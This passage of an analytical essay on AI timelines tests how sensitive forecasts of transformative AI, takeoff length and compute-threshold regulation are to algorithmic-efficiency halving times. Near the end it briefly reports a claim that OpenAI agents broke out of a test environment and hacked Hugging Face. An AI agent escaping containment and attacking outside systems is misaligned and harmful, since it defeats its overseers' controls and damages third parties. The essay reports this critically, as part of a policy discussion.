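The ten-year chances differ more than fourfold, so "at least one in four within a decade" is not a robust conclusion. Over 25 years, the chances range from 54% to 80%. The OOMs gained differ more over the longer period, but most of that difference no longer matters, because 15 OOMs close the largest gap the forecaster considers possible. At halving times of 8 months or less, developers pass 15 OOMs before the 25 years are up, and reaching 18 or 52 does not raise the chance further.

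The halving time also matters little over very short periods. After two years, the chance is 12% at a halving time of 2 months and zero at the other four values. The halving time matters most over intermediate periods, when most of the possible gaps have closed at some halving times but only a few have closed at others.

The forecast probability can't exceed 80% because the forecaster initially assigned a 20% chance to the approach itself being inadequate. Faster efficiency gains move the probability toward 80% sooner but can't raise that limit, because they don't help if the approach is inadequate. They would, however, make its failure evident sooner. At a halving time of 2 months, a forecaster still waiting for transformative AI in 2034 would have to conclude that the approach had failed. At 22 months, ten years without transformative AI would raise the probability of failure only from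 20% to 24%.

### What would break the claim

Someone who is sure that the gap is large and expects compute to stop growing would reject the claim for most halving times. With a gap of exactly 12 OOMs and no growth in physical compute, arrival takes 73 years at a halving time of 22 months, 47 years at 14 months, and still 27 years at 8 months.

The next table returns to the forecaster's original beliefs and changes one at a time. The claim fails wherever the chance is below 25%.

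| Change to the example | H = 22 | H = 14 | H = 8 | H = 5 | H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Compute stops growing after five years | 27% | 43% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Compute doesn't grow at all | 7% | 23% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| After five years, efficiency gains slow as much as compute growth | 39% | 47% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| After five years, compute and efficiency both stop improving | 5% | 9% | 15% | 24% | 60% |
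| Efficiency can improve by at most five more OOMs | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gap between 3 and 23 OOMs | 32% | 42% | 61% | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between 10 and 15 OOMs | 18% | 55% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% weight on "never by this route" | 27% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Wide use takes 15 years after the technology exists | 18% | 24% | 37% | 55% | 80% |

The claim weakens most if compute and efficiency stop growing together. Whitfill and colleagues' model suggests something similar could happen, because its efficiency gains depend on a growing supply of experiments. In that model, though, the gains would fade gradually instead of stopping at once. A slowdown weakens the claim much less. If efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute growth, the claim still holds at every halving time.

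Delays in adoption matter because a capable system in a laboratory hasn't yet transformed the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts the common expectation that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrives with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. If wide use took 15 years, the technology would have to exist within ten, and the claim would fail at halving times of 14 and 22 months.

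### Evidence that does not come from halving times

The forecaster's beliefs are invented, so the example shows only that the halving time would rarely determine the answer for someone who held them. Judging whether one in four is reasonable requires other evidence.

#### A prior from the history of research

In his 2021 report, Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into the field and that it hadn't yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

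Laplace's rule of succession is a standard tool for such problems. If something has failed n times in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years of failure, it would have given AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the following year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the rule also implies that researchers had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. He points out in the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* that the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance whether an attempt lasts a day or 30 years.

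In his replacement, the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/γ. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

1 / (γ + n)

Davidson considered how often ambitious research fields reach their main goals and chose a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year of research. After 64 years without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, which gives about 4% by 2036. Calendar years may be a poor measure of effort, so he also counted each 1% increase in total research work as an attempt, which gave 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run instead gave 15%. Combining these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

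On its own, then, this method counts against the claim. Its central estimate is below one in four even for the end of the century, and the years since have lowered it for the near future. Once Davidson assumed no AGI by 2025, the figure for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. (The method isn't completely free of efficiency estimates either, since the version based on compute uses Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving to compare research with compute.)

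But Davidson meant the result as a starting point for someone who would then consider the state of AI. Suppose that person starts with a 10% chance of AGI by 2051. To reach 25%, they need evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Since 2020, AI has gone from GPT-3 to models that can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. This progress is probably strong enough evidence, though nobody can calculate the ratio.

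#### Surveys

AI researchers, who know what the systems can do, give much higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. Forecasts that can shift this far in a year aren't precise, but even the 2060 date would probably leave at least a one-in-four chance by 2051.

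The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026. It sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

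The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, the top level. An effect as large as the industrial revolution's would rank at about the level of agriculture, so these experts gave roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI within 14 years. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, but the difference may also arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a product of medians.

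Survey forecasts can also fall behind AI progress. The median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was between 3 and 4 hours, but METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. These were near-term forecasts, and people who underestimate next year's models can still overestimate AI's effect on the world by 2051.

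#### People who disagree about dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long expected AI to take more time than many of his colleagues do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes him as having publicly argued for timelines of several decades. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on a podcast that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Despite this lower estimate, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so he puts about an even chance on it within 14 years.

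Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a lower milestone much sooner. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Even if Erdil is right about the dates and both co-founders are wrong, an estimate of one in four within 25 years would still be cautious.

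Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these people work on AI or forecast it for a living and know one another's arguments. Alexander also notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that people who name dates beyond the 2040s tend to expect the current approach to fail. In the worked example, such people would put well over 20% on "never by this route". They disagree with Erdil mainly about that probability, which no measurement of the halving time can settle.

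### Objections

#### The forecast only assumes that hardware keeps improving

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rests essentially on Moore's law, meaning the long trend of computing becoming exponentially cheaper. If that trend continues indefinitely, someone will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of computation, even as much as took place over all of evolution. The report's conclusion would then follow from that assumption, and the rest of the model would add little.

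Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast assumes some background conditions, such as no meteor striking first. Given those conditions, he considers Cotra's model useful because it estimates when the required compute becomes affordable. He also thinks AGI will probably come before Moore's law ends.

For the 25-year claim, the objection is weaker when the halving time is shorter. With no growth in compute, the forecaster's chance is 7% at a halving time of 22 months and 23% at 14 months, so the claim does depend on hardware growth in those cases. At 8 months the chance is 55%, and efficiency gains alone are enough to support the claim. Cotra assumed halving times of 24 to 42 months, so the objection is stronger against her model than against a present-day one.

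The claim also depends on less hardware growth than the objection suggests. It holds at all five halving times if compute grows fourfold a year for five more years and then stops growing. Companies can get most of that growth by buying more chips, without waiting for better ones. But the margin is small. If compute instead grows at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year for those five years and then stops, the chance at a 22-month halving time falls to 21%.

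#### Nobody knows the real requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, attacked the comparison with biology itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The post includes an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters, one of whom estimates the brain's computing power from the retina and expects supercomputers to reach that level, 10 trillion operations a second, by about 2010. Actual supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, and human-level AI did not follow.

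Yudkowsky's explanation is that evolution and engineers search for intelligence in such different ways that knowing how much compute one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He argues that a forecaster would need to know how to build AGI to know how much compute it takes, and by then it would be nearly finished. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the milder criticism that Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it shouldn't make anyone much more certain about dates than they were before.

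Both are good reasons to distrust a specific year, but not knowing the requirement is no reason to think it is large. If the forecaster widens the range of possible gaps to 3 to 23 OOMs, the lowest 25-year chance is still 32%. To get below 25% at a halving time of 22 months, they would have to be fairly confident that the gap is more than about ten OOMs, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't justify that confidence. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would find a better approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s.

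Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of the criticism and makes a weaker claim for the method. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way Cotra modelled. But on her figures, by 2060 they could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if that weren't enough, which on most subjects he would translate into a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

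He considered any probability from 25% to 75% by 2060 defensible. The bottom of that range matches the claim's figure, but for a date nine years later.

#### The current approach lacks something essential

Perhaps no amount of effective compute will be enough to produce transformative AI. Karnofsky allows that some important tasks may be impossible to learn even with enormous amounts of trial and error, or that developers may never find suitable data and training environments for them. A shorter halving time wouldn't help in either case, because efficiency gains only reduce the cost of training that works.

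The possibility of "never by this route" is the best reason to reject the claim, but the example represents it only as a number. The lowest 25-year chance falls below 25% only if that number exceeds about 63%. The long failure to build AGI doesn't justify so high a number. In Davidson's framework, someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible, and otherwise a 1-in-300 chance of arriving in the first year, would have raised the chance of impossibility only to 23% by 2020, because they should have expected decades of failure even if AGI were possible.

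Particular weaknesses in current systems are better evidence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still believes this, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo discounts such weaknesses because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research, and that problems like needing far more data than people do will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for that acceleration is strong enough to rely on.

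If the current approach failed, researchers would still have 25 years to find another. The example leaves out the chance that they would succeed, so its probability of transformative AI is somewhat too low.

### Verdict

The claim that transformative AI has at least a one-in-four chance of arriving within 25 years is **conditionally robust**. In the worked example it holds at all five halving times, and the lowest chance is more than twice what it requires. The verdict depends on these conditions:

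- The weight on "never by this route" is no more than about 60%, and the forecaster isn't confident that the gap exceeds ten OOMs.
- Physical compute keeps growing. At a halving time of 22 months it has to grow about 440-fold over the whole 25 years, which takes a little over four years at the leading developers' present pace.
- Efficiency gains continue after compute growth slows, even if they slow too.
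- Wide use follows within about ten years of the technology.

At halving times of 8 months or less, the claim holds even if compute does not grow, provided that efficiency can keep improving without that growth.

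## How long a takeoff lasts

Even if nobody can say which year AI will become transformative, the speed of the change matters. A government could rewrite laws and retrain workers during a ten-year transition, but could do very little during a six-month one.

Forecasters use "takeoff" for two periods. The first, the automation phase, runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The second, the superintelligence phase, runs from full automation to AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Forecasting a takeoff of less than a year is fairly common for the superintelligence phase but bold for the automation phase.

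### Davidson's estimates

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a median of about three years for the automation phase. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as automated once companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of trying and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. He starts the phase at 20% of tasks because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, and by 50% the world might already be changing enormously. AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour.

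His best guess is that AI able to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of four OOMs, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He then estimated how fast developers would cross it, adding one consideration at a time:

| What the estimate includes | Length of the automation phase |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
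| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also helps with research and raises economic output | 5 years |
| All inputs vary at random (median) | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Help from AI makes the largest difference, cutting the takeoff from 12 years to 5. The random variation shortens the median further, because the gap can't be very large in cases where full automation is easy to achieve, and because in some cases AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

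The middle 80% of the simulated cases range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson widened this range to between 0.3 and 20 years for his own forecast, to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and using AI that the model leaves out. He gave about a one-in-five chance that the automation phase would last less than ten months.

Davidson expected the superintelligence phase to take less than a year, although he studied it less closely. He argued that full automation would let developers put more than ten times as much effort into software research, and he estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. That is faster than the 30% a year that Crox and Alexander attribute to his simulation. Both parts of this argument concern the speed of efficiency gains, so the halving time matters more here than for arrival dates.

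### Why a takeoff is more sensitive to the halving time

Suppose physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year during the automation phase and AI makes efficiency gains s times as fast as before. The time needed to cross a four-OOM gap is then

years = 4 / (0.60 + s × 3.61/H)

where H is the halving time before AI began to help. The table compares three illustrative cases. In the middle one, the speed-up grows from 1× to 10× as developers cross the gap, by the same factor for each order of magnitude.

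| Halving time H (months) | No speed-up | Speed-up grows from 1× to 10× | 10× speed-up throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5.2 years | 3.5 years | 21 months |
| 14 | 4.7 years | 2.9 years | 15 months |
| 8 | 3.8 years | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| 5 | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years | 2.6 months |

The longest duration is about three times the shortest without a speed-up, and about eight times with a tenfold speed-up. The gap widens because the speed-up raises efficiency's share of growth, from 43% to 88% at a halving time of 8 months. Growth in physical compute then contributes so little that the durations differ almost as much as the halving times do.

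The uncertainty in calendar time shrinks from three and a half years to about a year and a half, but the remaining uncertainty is still a problem for anyone who has to respond. With a tenfold speed-up, a law that took a year to write would be ready before full automation if the halving time were 14 or 22 months, but not if it were 8 months or less.

The middle column is more realistic than the last one, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks won't speed up research as much as AI that can do all of them. Progress therefore speeds up a lot during the phase. At a starting halving time of 8 months, developers take 17 months to cross the first two OOMs and 8 months to cross the last two. Someone who judged the remaining time from the progress so far would expect full automation much later than it would arrive.

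The size of the gap is another large source of uncertainty. With a halving time of 8 months and no speed-up, Davidson's range of one to eight OOMs gives a takeoff of just under a year to more than seven and a half years.

A forecaster could reduce the dependence on H by measuring the gap in years of past progress. Suppose going from the 20% level to full automation would take four years at the old pace. A shorter halving time would then imply a larger gap in OOMs, as it does in trend forecasts, which would partly offset the faster progress. With a tenfold speed-up, the automation phase would last 16 months at a halving time of 22 months and 6 months at a halving time of 2 months, a difference of less than threefold. But forecasters would need a good record of how AI's share of cognitive tasks has risen, and Davidson warns that this share is hard to measure.

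#### From full automation to superintelligence

The length of the superintelligence phase follows the halving time even more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence takes another three OOMs of effective compute, or about ten doublings. If efficiency improves at ten times its earlier rate, each doubling takes a tenth of the old halving time, so all ten take one halving time. Physical compute stays nearly constant over so short a period, so the phase lasts 2, 5, 8, 14 or 22 months at the five test values.

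Davidson's estimate of "less than a year" therefore holds only at the three shortest of the five halving times. His own figure of about one doubling a year puts the estimate right at the boundary. The real distance could easily be one order of magnitude or six. Ten times the research effort also might not produce ten times the progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

### Whether progress speeds up or fades

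The starting rate sets the timescale, but whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson expresses this as a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each efficiency gain lets developers run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, the added researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. A shorter halving time also raises the estimate of r, because it means efficiency has been growing faster. If research inputs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, as in Crox's update of Davidson's model, r would be above 1 at halving times of 2, 5 and 8 months and below 1 at 14 and 22 months.

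Methods that save more compute in larger training runs could make estimates of r too high. Developers have usually scaled up their training runs after discovering such a method, which increased the measured gain, but they could not do so during a takeoff with a fixed number of chips. Davidson argued in November 2026 that the overestimate is probably small, because AI companies likely measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between measurements. In an example with invented numbers, a measured gain of about 3.3× falls only to 2.5× when the training run stays the same size, even with a full year between models. The argument is weaker for estimates that cover a decade, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, because training runs grew much more over that time.

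### How AI is changing the halving time

So far, H has meant the halving time before AI speeds up research. Anthropic is probably past that stage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

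The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the lower figure misleading.

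METR also says its estimate could be too high because an earlier period was unusually slow. That period wasn't slow for the industry as a whole. It includes the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the cause of an earlier acceleration.

Figures for how efficiency itself has changed aren't public. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, among other evidence, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to infer efficiency gains from the overall pace of progress.

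#### What a doubling of progress implies

Because growth in training compute did not speed up, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that efficiency must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

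The required speed-up depends on the original halving time, H, in months. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, efficiency gains must become 2 + H/6 times as fast. The 2 doubles efficiency's own contribution, and the H/6 makes up for compute's contribution staying the same.

| Halving time before (months) | Speed-up in efficiency gains | Halving time now (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5.7× | 3.9 |
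| 14 | 4.3× | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.3× | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.8× | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3× | 0.9 |

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to an original halving time of 3 to 6 months. The new halving times differ by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 11, because a slower starting rate needs a larger speed-up to produce the same overall result. But the estimate of doubled progress is uncertain. For an original halving time of 8 months, the new halving time would be 4.7 months if progress accelerated 1.3-fold and 1.4 months if it accelerated threefold.

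If Anthropic kept up a doubled pace but got no faster, it would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in half the time it would take with no speed-up. The automation phase would last between 10 and 31 months across the five test values.

#### Whether the acceleration will continue

Bot Mutiny reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so it has mainly made researchers more productive.

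Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be to speed up efficiency gains by two to three times. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she puts the required multiple today at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their work by about twelve. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra says the true number could be much higher or lower.

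Cotra's calculation also shows how the acceleration could fade. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to multiply their work by a growing factor just to keep progress at the new pace. If AI's help grows faster than that, progress continues to accelerate. She writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could reasonably have missed the change in pace, because Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. Scores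 from unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate look more likely. This matters for takeoff because a single jump shortens the remaining gap only once, whereas a faster rate shortens the time needed for each remaining order of magnitude.

Even people close to the work had trouble recognising the acceleration as it happened. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. If insiders can disagree for months about whether an acceleration has begun, we can't expect to date the start of a takeoff precisely.

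#### Google's contrary finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research. Google had automated parts of the process, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

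Google DeepMind's position may already have changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have been referring to later models than the October report covered, or using a looser standard for what counts as a major factor.

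The findings at Google and Anthropic could both be right. The companies use different models and organise their research differently, and AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up the slowest steps in its research. If both findings are right, the industry no longer has a single halving time. If both companies started at 8 months and only Anthropic doubled its overall pace, Anthropic would cross a four-OOM gap in 1.9 years and Google in 3.8. The length of a takeoff would depend on the fastest developer and on how quickly others could copy its methods.

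### Verdict

Conclusions about how long a takeoff lasts are **not robust**. Even the claim that the automation phase will last at least a year fails for some credible halving times. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and fourfold compute growth, the claim holds at a halving time of 22 months unless AI speeds up efficiency gains by a factor of more than 21. That limit falls to 7.5 at 8 months and 1.9 at 2 months. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's halving time used to be 2 months, the company has already passed the 1.9 limit.

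Partial automation comes before full automation at every halving time, because AI that can do some cognitive tasks needs less effective compute than AI that can do all of them. If AI adds to the total research effort, the remaining phases are also shorter than they would have been without its help, whatever the starting rate.

The claim that the superintelligence phase will be shorter than the automation phase is **conditionally robust**. It holds at all five halving times, even without further growth in compute, if the speed-up grows from 1× to 10× during the automation phase and then stays at 10×, and if superintelligence is less than about six orders of magnitude beyond full automation. It could fail if ideas became so hard to find that AI researchers could not sustain the 10× speed-up.

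## Fixed training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want safety rules in place before a takeoff have to decide which developers the rules will cover. Several governments use a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the law covers a model or its developer. The aim is to regulate only the few companies whose models might pose new dangers.

People often assume that a fixed training-compute threshold will keep covering both models of a given ability and the largest developers. These two claims need separate tests, because the first depends much more on the efficiency doubling time.

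### The laws

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the Act treats general-purpose models above that figure as posing systemic risk, so their providers have extra duties. These duties have applied since August 2025. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

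California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and a report on each frontier model they release. Smaller companies above the compute threshold only have to provide a high-level report.

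New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too.

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would cut the SB 53 threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects the bill to pass in similar form. It follows a November report in which the state government recommended mandatory standards and independent testing (described in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

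### How a given ability slips below the line

If some worrying ability took exactly 10^26 FLOP to train when SB 53 came into force, the compute it needs would fall to 10^25 FLOP after 3.3 halvings.

| Halving time H (months) | FLOP needed after one year | Months until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Yearly cut that would keep the threshold level with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 73 | 31% |
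| 14 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 47 | 45% |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 27 | 65% |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7 | 98% |

The threshold fails at every halving time tested. With the longest, a developer can reproduce the ability using a tenth of the compute by early 2032, and with the shortest, by the summer of 2026. Shorter halving times deserve more weight here than in a forecast of arrival dates, because how long the threshold works depends on the rate of catch-up progress.

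A threshold lasts longer if lawmakers set it well below the training compute at which a dangerous ability first appears. If the ability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP, the third column gives the number of months for which a 10^26 FLOP threshold covers every model with that ability. Each further order of magnitude of margin adds the same number of months. In this example, AB 1 would cover all such models for 27 months if the halving time is 8 months, but for only 7 months if it is 2 months.

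Negotiators agreed on the EU's older figure in December 2023, so three years of efficiency gains have already weakened it. At a halving time of 8 months, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train then would take about 4 × 10^23 now. At 22 months, it would take 3 × 10^24. At 2 months, it would take 4 × 10^19, roughly what Karpathy's $73 run used to match GPT-2. It isn't credible that so little compute could train such a model, so efficiency can't have improved that fast for the whole three years, although it may be improving that fast now.

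### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added the same day that some had used far less (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). The totals include later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

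Kaplan also expects the problem to get worse. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one model, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. The developer would still need a huge amount of compute, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data.

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company has little reason to invent evidence for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, though the efficiency claim also makes Anthropic look good.

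Anthropic's disclosure gave no figure for any particular model and did not say which ones were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer with those methods could now train a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also doesn't know its competitors' figures, so its statement that outside estimates have been too high applies only to its own models.

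Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the training-compute threshold is enough. But the requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't cover models below the threshold.

McCandlish also said that California's reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left a security incident outside regulation. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evidence for his claim is thin. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports the state's explanation that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which could refer to the amount of harm instead of compute.

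### Whether the largest developers stay above the line

The largest developers can easily afford to cross 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of that size then costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Josh You estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumptions, most of the Claude models released in 2026 cost less than that to train, so a company that can afford a larger run won't necessarily choose one.

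A company that limits its training runs to avoid regulation would give up less if efficiency were improving quickly. Imagine a developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP while its rivals start there and increase their runs fourfold a year, with everyone using the same methods. After two years the rivals have 16 times as much effective compute. That puts them 19 months ahead if the halving time is 22 months, but only 6 months ahead if it is 2 months, because faster efficiency gains deliver the same 16-fold increase much sooner.

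A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that nobody is especially worried about. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Raising the threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models. If the threshold rose fourfold a year along with the largest training runs, the effective compute available below it would grow about 11-fold a year at a halving time of 8 months, compared with 2.8-fold under a fixed threshold. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability, even though covering only the leading models requires raising it.

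### The case for keeping a threshold

Before training starts, a developer can calculate a model's training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, but can't yet test the model's abilities. The calculation takes almost no effort, and an auditor can check it against records.

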